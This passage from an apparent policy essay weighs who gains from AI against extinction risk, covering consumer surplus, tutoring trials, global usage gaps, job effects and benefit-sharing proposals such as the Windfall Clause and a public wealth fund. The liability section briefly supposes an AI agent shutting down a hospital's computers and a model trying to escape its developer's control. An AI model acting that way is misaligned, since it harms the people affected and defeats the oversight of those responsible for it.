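More than a billion people use AI, and most of them probably pay nothing. OpenAI has just over 100 million paying users, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). It has earned little from its other users so far. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year (Landymore, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, 2026), about 2% of OpenAI's annualised revenue.

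A free product can be valuable to its users. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. If a student would pay up to $30 a month for a chatbot but gets it free, the surplus is $30 a month, and none of it appears in the company's accounts.

In *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated this surplus for the United States. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and the average was $98. Multiplying this by twelve months and about 82 million users gives roughly $97 billion for 2024.

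This annual benefit is hard to compare with a share price, which covers all the profits buyers expect in future. A benefit of $97 billion a year forever, discounted at 5% a year, is worth about $1.9 trillion today. OpenAI and Anthropic together are worth about $2.5 trillion. So American users' total gains may be nearly as large as the two companies' value, especially as use has grown a lot since 2024, but many more people share them.

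| Group | Number | What the figure measures | Average for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | 7 | Shares after the first day's trading | $23 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | 5,300 | Shares and options after the first day's trading | $51 million |
| Richest 1% of US households | 1.3 million | Rise in all shares, April to June 2026 | $4 million |
| Poorer half of US households | 65 million | Rise in all shares, April to June 2026 | Less than $1,700 |
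| US users of generative AI | 82 million | Value beyond price, 2024 | $1,180 |

The household figures are rough because they are based on the assumption that each group gained from the rise in proportion to the shares it held, and because they include companies that have nothing to do with AI. The averages also don't show differences within each group, such as between Anthropic's first engineers and people it hired last month.

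The users' figure is also open to doubt. People often demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Some may value AI mainly because their classmates or competitors use it, and they would lose much less if everyone gave it up together. Multiplying $1,180 by a billion users would also be a mistake, because poor people would probably ask for far less money even if the chatbot helped them more.

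Trials that measure results instead of money avoid that last problem. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which teachers led lessons with an AI tutor for eight weeks. The pupils' mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which is more than a year of typical progress and enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. This large benefit for children in one of the world's poorest countries suggests that AI's gains need not stay in rich ones.

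Stronger students gained the most, however, so the tutor may have widened the gap between pupils. Google was also testing its own tutor. Results elsewhere have been weaker. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that students in 18 Tennessee middle schools seldom used an AI tutor, and that gains were small and similar to those without one. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) found that access to a tutor at an American university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. The effects seem to depend a lot on how teachers use the technology.

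Since these benefits come from AI that already exists, they do little to justify the danger of superintelligence.

### Rich and poor countries

People in richer countries use AI more. In the second half of 2025, 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with 14.1% in the global South, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026). Use grew in both regions, but the gap widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. Microsoft estimates these rates from data on its own products and adjusts for people who use other devices, so the figures are approximate, especially where few people own a computer.

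The differences between individual countries are larger. The Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude, compared each country's share of use with its share of the world's working-age population. In its September 2025 edition, Singapore's share of use was about 4.6 times its share of that population, and Nigeria's was about a fifth. Richer countries generally used Claude more. The index covers only one company's product, and people in Nigeria may prefer a cheaper one.

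In arguing that everyone has a claim to benefit from AI, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that two billion people have no internet access. These people cannot use even a free chatbot. Some may gain indirectly, for instance if a clinic uses AI to read X-rays or a radio station broadcasts a better weather forecast, but counts of users don't include these gains.

Forecasts of growth show a similar gap. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025) that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. Rich countries have better infrastructure, easier access to the technology and more office work that AI can speed up. The United Nations Development Programme warned in *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) that AI could make poorer countries fall further behind after a long period of catching up.

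Slower income growth in a poor country can be worth more to people there, measured in years of life at their present quality, than faster growth is to people in a rich one. Suppose AI permanently raised incomes by 10% in the United States and 4% in Malawi. An American who spends $40,000 a year would gain $4,000, and a farmer who lives on $800 would gain $32. With the logarithmic utility from the earlier example, the American's gain over 40 years would be worth about 0.64 years of present-quality life, and the farmer's about 0.75. The farmer could therefore accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe than the American, 1.8% against 1.6%. So projections that rich countries will grow faster do not prove that poor people get a worse balance of risk and gains. Poor people would get a worse balance if the growth in Malawi went to a few landowners and telephone companies and never reached the farmer,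 and national averages would not show whether that had happened.

### Jobs and who expects to benefit

AI's effect on jobs may matter more to people who live on wages than any chatbot, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but saw no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring much, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure. Young office workers in some countries may already be losing jobs or job offers to AI, though a weak economy could explain some of the decline.

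The public expects less from AI than experts do. In 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts whether the growing use of AI was more likely to benefit or harm them personally (*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Among the public, 24% expected to benefit, 43% expected harm and the rest were unsure. Among the experts, 76% expected to benefit and 15% expected harm. Both groups could be right, since people who work in AI have more to gain from it. The question covered each person's life as a whole, so the answers don't show whether people were thinking of jobs, money or something else. Opinions may also have changed since 2024.

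The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave a more than 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm within five years by centralising power, even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the risks. They said the same of harm through inequality and unemployment. The study's threshold for catastrophe is low, so these claims are much weaker than they sound, but they do show that many experts see unequal gains as a danger in their own right.

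### Gains that nobody can measure yet

For most people, none of these gains comes close to justifying a 5% risk of extinction. An American who valued using a chatbot at $1,180 a year would gain far less than the $14,900 a year that the office worker in the earlier example needed to break even. Defenders of advanced AI don't claim otherwise. They base their case on gains that may come later, such as treatments for ageing and much faster growth. Today's figures are weak evidence about who would receive those gains.

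Share prices are the closest thing to a forecast of future gains, but they cover only what companies expect to keep. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimates that innovators in the United States kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI companies kept the same share, the $2.5 trillion combined value of OpenAI and Anthropic would imply more than $110 trillion of benefits for everyone else.

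This is one of the better arguments for expecting the gains to spread. Competition is already pushing prices down, and OpenAI's recent growth came partly from large price cuts. But Nordhaus's figure is an average over inventions that mostly made workers more productive. If AI replaced workers instead, more of the income might go to the owners of the machines, and people who had lost their wages would benefit less from low prices. A company far ahead of its rivals could also charge more.

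Share prices are even less informative about the danger. Extinction would make Anthropic's shares worthless, along with government bonds and money in the bank. An investor who sees a 5% chance of extinction therefore has little reason to prefer a savings account to AI shares, so a high share price doesn't show that investors think the technology is safe.

Better measurements could still settle part of the dispute. Researchers could repeat Collis and Brynjolfsson's experiment in Malawi and rural Azerbaijan, and record changes in health and schooling as well as dollars. Household surveys could track whether AI raises the incomes of people who own no shares. At a 5% risk, the farmer in the earlier example needs a lasting gain worth about $93 a year, which a large trial could detect. For medicine, the most useful figures would be the price of each new treatment AI helps develop and how many years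 it takes to reach poor countries.

Some of these measurements would come too late to inform a decision to build superintelligence, because nobody can observe how its benefits spread until it exists. AI-designed drugs that arrive before then could serve as a test of how widely the benefits would spread. If companies and governments are slow to get those drugs to the people who need them, it would be hard to believe they will do better with a cure for ageing.

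## Whether the gains could be shared widely enough

If the gains from AI do not spread widely on their own, governments and companies could still share them. Benefit sharing is any arrangement that passes gains to people who would not otherwise receive them. It could give the farmer in the four-person example a reason to accept the danger, but only if the payments were large enough and the farmer could count on getting them.

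### How much people would need

Each person in the example has 40 years to lose. With a risk of *p* and an existing gain of *B* years, a person breaks even when benefit sharing adds

40*p* / (1 − *p*) − *B*

years in the good outcome. At a 5% risk, the first term is about 2.1 years. The farmer gains 0.2 years anyway and so needs another 1.9. The office worker gains 2 and needs only another 0.1, or about five weeks. The founder and the shareholder need nothing. These amounts would only just pass the mutual advantage test, and everyone else would still prefer the founder's package.

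In money alone, the 2.1 years would cost about $93 a year for the farmer and $14,900 for the worker, as before. The farmer's payment is affordable. One person in ten lives on the equivalent of less than $3 a day, according to World Bank figures that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite. Paying each of these roughly 800 million people $93 a year would cost about $74 billion a year, which is more than OpenAI's annual revenue but less than a thousandth of world output.

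Compensating people in rich countries would cost far more. Bostrom and colleagues imagine an economy in which 5% of output could give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year and excellent healthcare. The income alone would cost about $304 trillion a year for the 7.6 billion people alive when they made the calculation. World output would have to be about $6 quadrillion a year, 75 times its 2017 level, or about 50 times after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries.

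That is about six doublings, which would take about 210 years at the past century's pace, when output per person doubled roughly every 35 years. The economist Robin Hanson has argued that once machines match human intelligence, the economy could double every year or even every month. If he is right, paying everyone $40,000 would soon be easy, but it will not be possible for generations if AI speeds up growth only a little.

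By comparison, an equal split of 5% of the 2017 world economy would have given everyone about $533 a year. That is nearly six times what the farmer needs at a 5% risk, but less than 4% of what the office worker needs. So today's economy could compensate the world's poorest people, while the office worker would have to rely on an AI boom or on gains other than cash, such as better medicine.

### Payment before the launch or after it

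Nobody can receive money after human extinction, so companies and governments have to pay people before the AI launch or promise to pay them if AI goes well.

Money in advance is safer for the villagers, because they would know whether it had arrived while there was still time to object. But replacing $93 a year for 40 years with a lump sum would cost about $3,700 per person, ignoring interest. For 800 million people, the total would be about $3 trillion, roughly equal to the five big technology companies' spending commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic, which still make operating losses, could not pay it.

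People who promise to share the gains pay nothing until the gains arrive, and by then they should be very rich. But they may not keep the promise. If the farmer thinks there is only a one in four chance of being paid, a promise of $93 a year is not enough, and it has to rise to about $440.

Experience with foreign aid gives the farmer some reason for doubt. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7% of their national income on aid. Only five of 31 countries exceeded this target in 2023, according to Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*. They point out that international commitments often lack strong enforcement. A company or state in control of a superintelligence might be even harder to hold to a promise to share the gains.

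A good reason to make binding promises to share the gains early is that nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence first. Most people would value a second million dollars less than the first, so Bostrom and colleagues think most parties would gain from a kind of insurance in which the winner shares with the rest. The winner would no longer need this insurance once the outcome was known.

### The proposals so far

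The main proposals differ in who would pay and in whether anyone could make them pay.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives | What triggers payment | Whether it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | AI companies that sign it | Humanity broadly | Profits above 0.1% of world output | By contract, once a company signs |
| Sanders's public wealth fund | Large US AI companies, in shares | Everyone in America | A one-time tax | Only if Congress passes the bill |
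| Shared computing power and model access | Governments, charities and AI companies | Developers and users in poorer countries | Each donor's decision | Usually not |
| UN fund for AI | Governments and philanthropies | Developing countries | Voluntary contributions | No |
| OpenAI's original profit cap | OpenAI's investors | A non-profit | Returns above a set limit | It did until OpenAI changed its structure |

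*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits, partly because "humanity at large will have borne the risk" of the innovations behind them. The donations would rise in brackets, like income tax. A company would give nothing from profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of those between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

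In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes about $488 billion. Divided among eight billion people, this is $61 each in 2010 dollars, or roughly $90 at today's prices. That is almost exactly what the farmer needs at a 5% risk. A smaller success would bring the farmer almost nothing. At today's world output of around $120 trillion, a company with $200 billion in profits would owe about $800 million, or ten cents per person. OpenAI and Anthropic would currently owe nothing.

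O'Keefe and colleagues argue that signing is cheap for a company that does it early enough. They suppose a company has a 1% chance of reaching such profits by 2060 and would then pay $488 billion every year. At a discount rate of 10%, the present value of the expected cost is about $649 million, some 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The argument is weaker now than it was in 2019, because investors who value a company at more than $1 trillion presumably give it much better odds than 1%, so signing would cost them more.

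American managers also have a legal duty to act in their company's interest. O'Keefe and colleagues think the clause is compatible with this duty because courts judge such decisions by their expected cost when the company makes them. They compare the clause with the share options Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed reasonable then but later brought him more than $5.3 billion. Dennis and colleagues are less sure, since the payments could outweigh any benefit to the company's reputation. In early 2025 they knew of no company in the AI supply chain, apart from OpenAI, whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold.

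Some critics would rather tax the profits and let elected governments spend them. Supporters of contracts reply that companies can sign them without waiting for a political majority, and that the money can cross borders, which tax revenue rarely does. The second point matters most for a farmer in Malawi. Sharing money across borders is also the idea behind the Windfall Trust, a fund that the Future of Life Institute has been designing. The fund would belong to all of humanity and pay everyone an income, starting with the most economically vulnerable. Yelizarova argues for a similar global dividend in *The Missing Institution*. The trust's capital would come from a small part of the wealth from AI, but no company has to contribute. The trust's researchers have since begun collecting policies for national governments. Few governments are developing such policies, according to the Windfall Trust's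 *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*.

National wealth funds have more political support, at least in the United States. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. An independent commission would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions that hurt the public. The bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

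Vice President JD Vance says that President Trump also supports giving Americans a stake in AI companies, though through "pre-distribution" rather than cash, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*. OpenAI has proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but it left open where the money would come from. Futurism objects that such a fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. According to Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net*, Altman now prefers collective ownership of computing power or shares to a fixed cash payment.

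One advantage of ownership over an income is that owners may have some say in what happens to the company. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* notes that a basic income gives citizens only very limited control of the capital that funds it.

But $1,000 a year would compensate the American office worker for only about a 0.4% risk, if AI brought the worker nothing else. The village girl in Azerbaijan would get nothing. If the fund split the same total among everyone on Earth, each person would receive about $44 a year, roughly half of what the farmer would need to make up for a 5% risk.

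### Sharing technology instead of money

Governments and companies can also share computing power or access to AI models. Dennis and colleagues suggest shared pools of computing power, subsidies for developers in poorer countries, and lower prices there. At the start of 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. It would be 30% of the farmer's income. Lower prices would help, but only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and one study found a figure of just 12% in rural areas.

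A subscription is also worth less to many people than the same amount of money. The farmer could spend $93 on fertiliser or school fees, or on a chatbot if that seemed more useful. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI found documented benefits already from some health and farming applications, but also found that access alone does not ensure them. One reason is that AI systems perform much worse in many less widely used languages.

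The largest international proposal is small compared with these needs. In February 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a Global Fund on AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Its target is $3 billion, which he said in a speech published by the United Nations is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. That is a one-time $3.75 for each of the 800 million poorest people. The money would come mainly from voluntary contributions and would help countries with almost no AI capacity reach a basic level within two to four years, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. Guterres was still preparing his recommendations in July, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

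In November, participants at a summit in Barbados proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's call to action urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries but does not oblige them to. A separate African programme, the AI 10 Billion Initiative, began moving from launch to delivery in October, according to the UN's development agency (UNDP 2026). Programmes like these could do a lot of good, but their sponsors do not present them as compensation for bearing a risk, and they are too small to serve that purpose.

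### What developers have promised

AI companies make broad promises about sharing the gains. Dennis and colleagues note that the first principle in OpenAI's charter is "broadly distributed benefits" and that Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Neither statement includes an amount or a date, so it would be hard to show that either company had broken its promise. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public good against shareholders' interests but does not require them to give away any profits.

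OpenAI once went further by capping investors' returns at a high limit, with everything above it going to a non-profit. By early 2025 the company was reportedly planning to abandon the cap because it put investors off, and by October the OpenAI Foundation instead held about a quarter of the company's shares. If OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, the non-profit will receive much less than it would have under the cap, because its stake brings it about 25 cents of each dollar above the old limit instead of the whole dollar.

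This was the strongest commitment of its kind by a leading developer, but it ended before it paid anyone. If a company can renegotiate such a promise with its investors, the promise is of little use to people who have no say in the negotiation.

### What liability can and cannot cover

Courts usually deal with risky activities by making people pay for the harm they cause. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If it became law, a hospital could sue the developer of an AI agent that shut down its computers. What a company owed would depend on the harm it did, not on its profits as under the Windfall Clause.

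Compensation would fail in disasters far smaller than extinction. US agencies value an average American life at $10 million. At that rate, Anthropic's entire value of at most $1.5 trillion would cover no more than 150,000 deaths, and its shares would be unlikely to keep their value after such a disaster.

The limit also weakens the company's reason to be careful. Suppose a project has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but a company worth $1.5 trillion can expect to pay no more than $15 billion, so it has a financial reason to consider only 15% of the expected damage. In such cases the Risk Compensation Principle favours payment for the risk itself. But even at $100,000 a life, the charge for a 5% chance of killing eight billion people would be $40 trillion, about a third of world output. No company could pay that in advance, so the charge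 would amount to a ban.

Liability for smaller accidents might still make extinction less likely. A company that tests its models more carefully to avoid lawsuits from hospitals may also discover that a model is trying to escape the company's control. How much this helps depends on how well the same precautions work against both dangers.

### Whether sharing access spreads the danger

Giving more people powerful AI also gives it to more people who might misuse it. Dennis and colleagues warn that shared systems could help states spy on their citizens or help terrorists develop biological weapons, and that developers cannot in practice recall a model after releasing it openly. Sharing computing power could also bring more competitors into AI development, which might lead companies to test their systems less. Dennis and colleagues think the harm could outweigh the benefits.

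Suppose wider access raised the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 6% in the four-person example. The farmer would be better off only if that access was worth more than about five months of life. Anyone who gained nothing from the change would lose nearly five months or more.

This is a strong objection to giving away the most capable models, but it does not apply to giving away cash, and it is a weak objection to sharing weather forecasts or a tool for reading X-rays. Developers can offer access to more general models through their own servers, where they can limit what users do. Cloud companies can check that nobody is using shared computers to train a dangerous system. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) also try to balance access with safety in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*.

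These controls have drawbacks for the people who accept them. A country that runs its clinics on a foreign model could lose access to that model in a political dispute. Dennis and colleagues worry that powerful states might threaten to cut off access, or might restrict a technology that would have spread anyway and then demand concessions for easing the restrictions. They compare the problem with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reduced a shared danger but left a lasting inequality between states with and without nuclear weapons. Unconditional money avoids most of these problems, which may be why it is the hardest kind of help to get.

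### Whether payment makes a reckless risk look acceptable

Sharing the gains could also weaken opposition to dangerous AI development. If a tenth of Malawi's budget came from a fund that owned shares in AI companies, a minister who pushed for those companies to slow down would be risking money for the country's hospitals. American voters could face a similar conflict under Sanders's bill, because slower development might reduce their dividends. The bill's commission could vote to slow development, but it would also run the fund that paid the dividends.

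A defender of benefit sharing can answer that having to pay for risk gives companies a reason to reduce it. A factory owner who has to pay the neighbours for every extra risk, for example, has a good reason to buy a safer boiler. But this works only if the payment rises with the risk, and under most of the proposals it doesn't. Under the Windfall Clause, a company that doubled the risk of extinction from 5% to 10% would owe the same share of its profits as before.

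If the payment followed the risk, it would have to more than double, from $93 to about $209 a year for the farmer. Someone would then have to estimate the risk. The company would have a reason to report a low figure, and even careful outsiders disagree widely. An independent body could set the figure, much as insurers set premiums, but it would have nothing like insurers' long records of fires and car crashes.

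So the objection is a reason to design payments carefully rather than withhold them. Refusing to pay the farmer would make people safer only if it led people to stop the project. Payment would not amount to consent, and a government that accepted the money could still demand a lower risk.

### Sharing more or risking less

A person with poor prospects can break even through larger gains or a smaller risk. The table shows the total gain a person would need at different levels of risk, and what that gain would cost if it came entirely in cash.

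| Risk of catastrophe | Gain needed | Farmer's payment | Office worker's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 years | $548 a year | $139,000 a year |
| 10% | 4.4 years | $209 a year | $37,900 a year |
| 5% | 2.1 years | $93 a year | $14,900 a year |
| 1% | 0.4 years | $17 a year | $2,500 a year |

As the risk quadruples from 5% to 20%, the worker's payment increases more than ninefold. This is partly because each extra dollar adds less to the worker's welfare than the last.

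A lower risk also makes it easier to compensate everyone else. At a 5% risk, the founder and shareholders in the group of a hundred could not do it. At 4% they barely could, by giving up 73 of the 75 years' worth they could spare. At 1% they would need to give up only about 10 of 88.

Safety has other advantages over payment. It benefits people whether or not a company keeps its promises, and it protects future generations, whom nobody could compensate for never existing. However, it does not reduce envy, and the eighty-five-year-old man might prefer guaranteed treatment to a ten-year delay that made the launch safer.

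Sharing the gains can also make catastrophe less likely. If two companies are racing for a $1 trillion prize, the loser gets nothing. If they agree beforehand to split half the prize equally, the winner gets $750 billion and the loser $250 billion, so the difference between winning and losing falls to $500 billion. Each then has less reason to cut corners to win. Such an agreement would do less to slow a race between governments, which may care more about military power than money.

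Benefit sharing could also persuade countries to join a safety treaty. A country with no AI industry would otherwise gain little directly from promising never to build dangerous AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to offer AI resources and technology to states that are not at the forefront, and to have members restrict trade in AI products with states that do not meet the treaty's standards.

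Countries would gain unequally from such a bargain. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions the argument that people who share the risk should share the benefits, but notes that many international agreements are closer to deals, in which each side gives something to get something it wants. The Netherlands could demand a lot in return for its cooperation because it is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. Malawi has much less to offer, although its people face the same danger.
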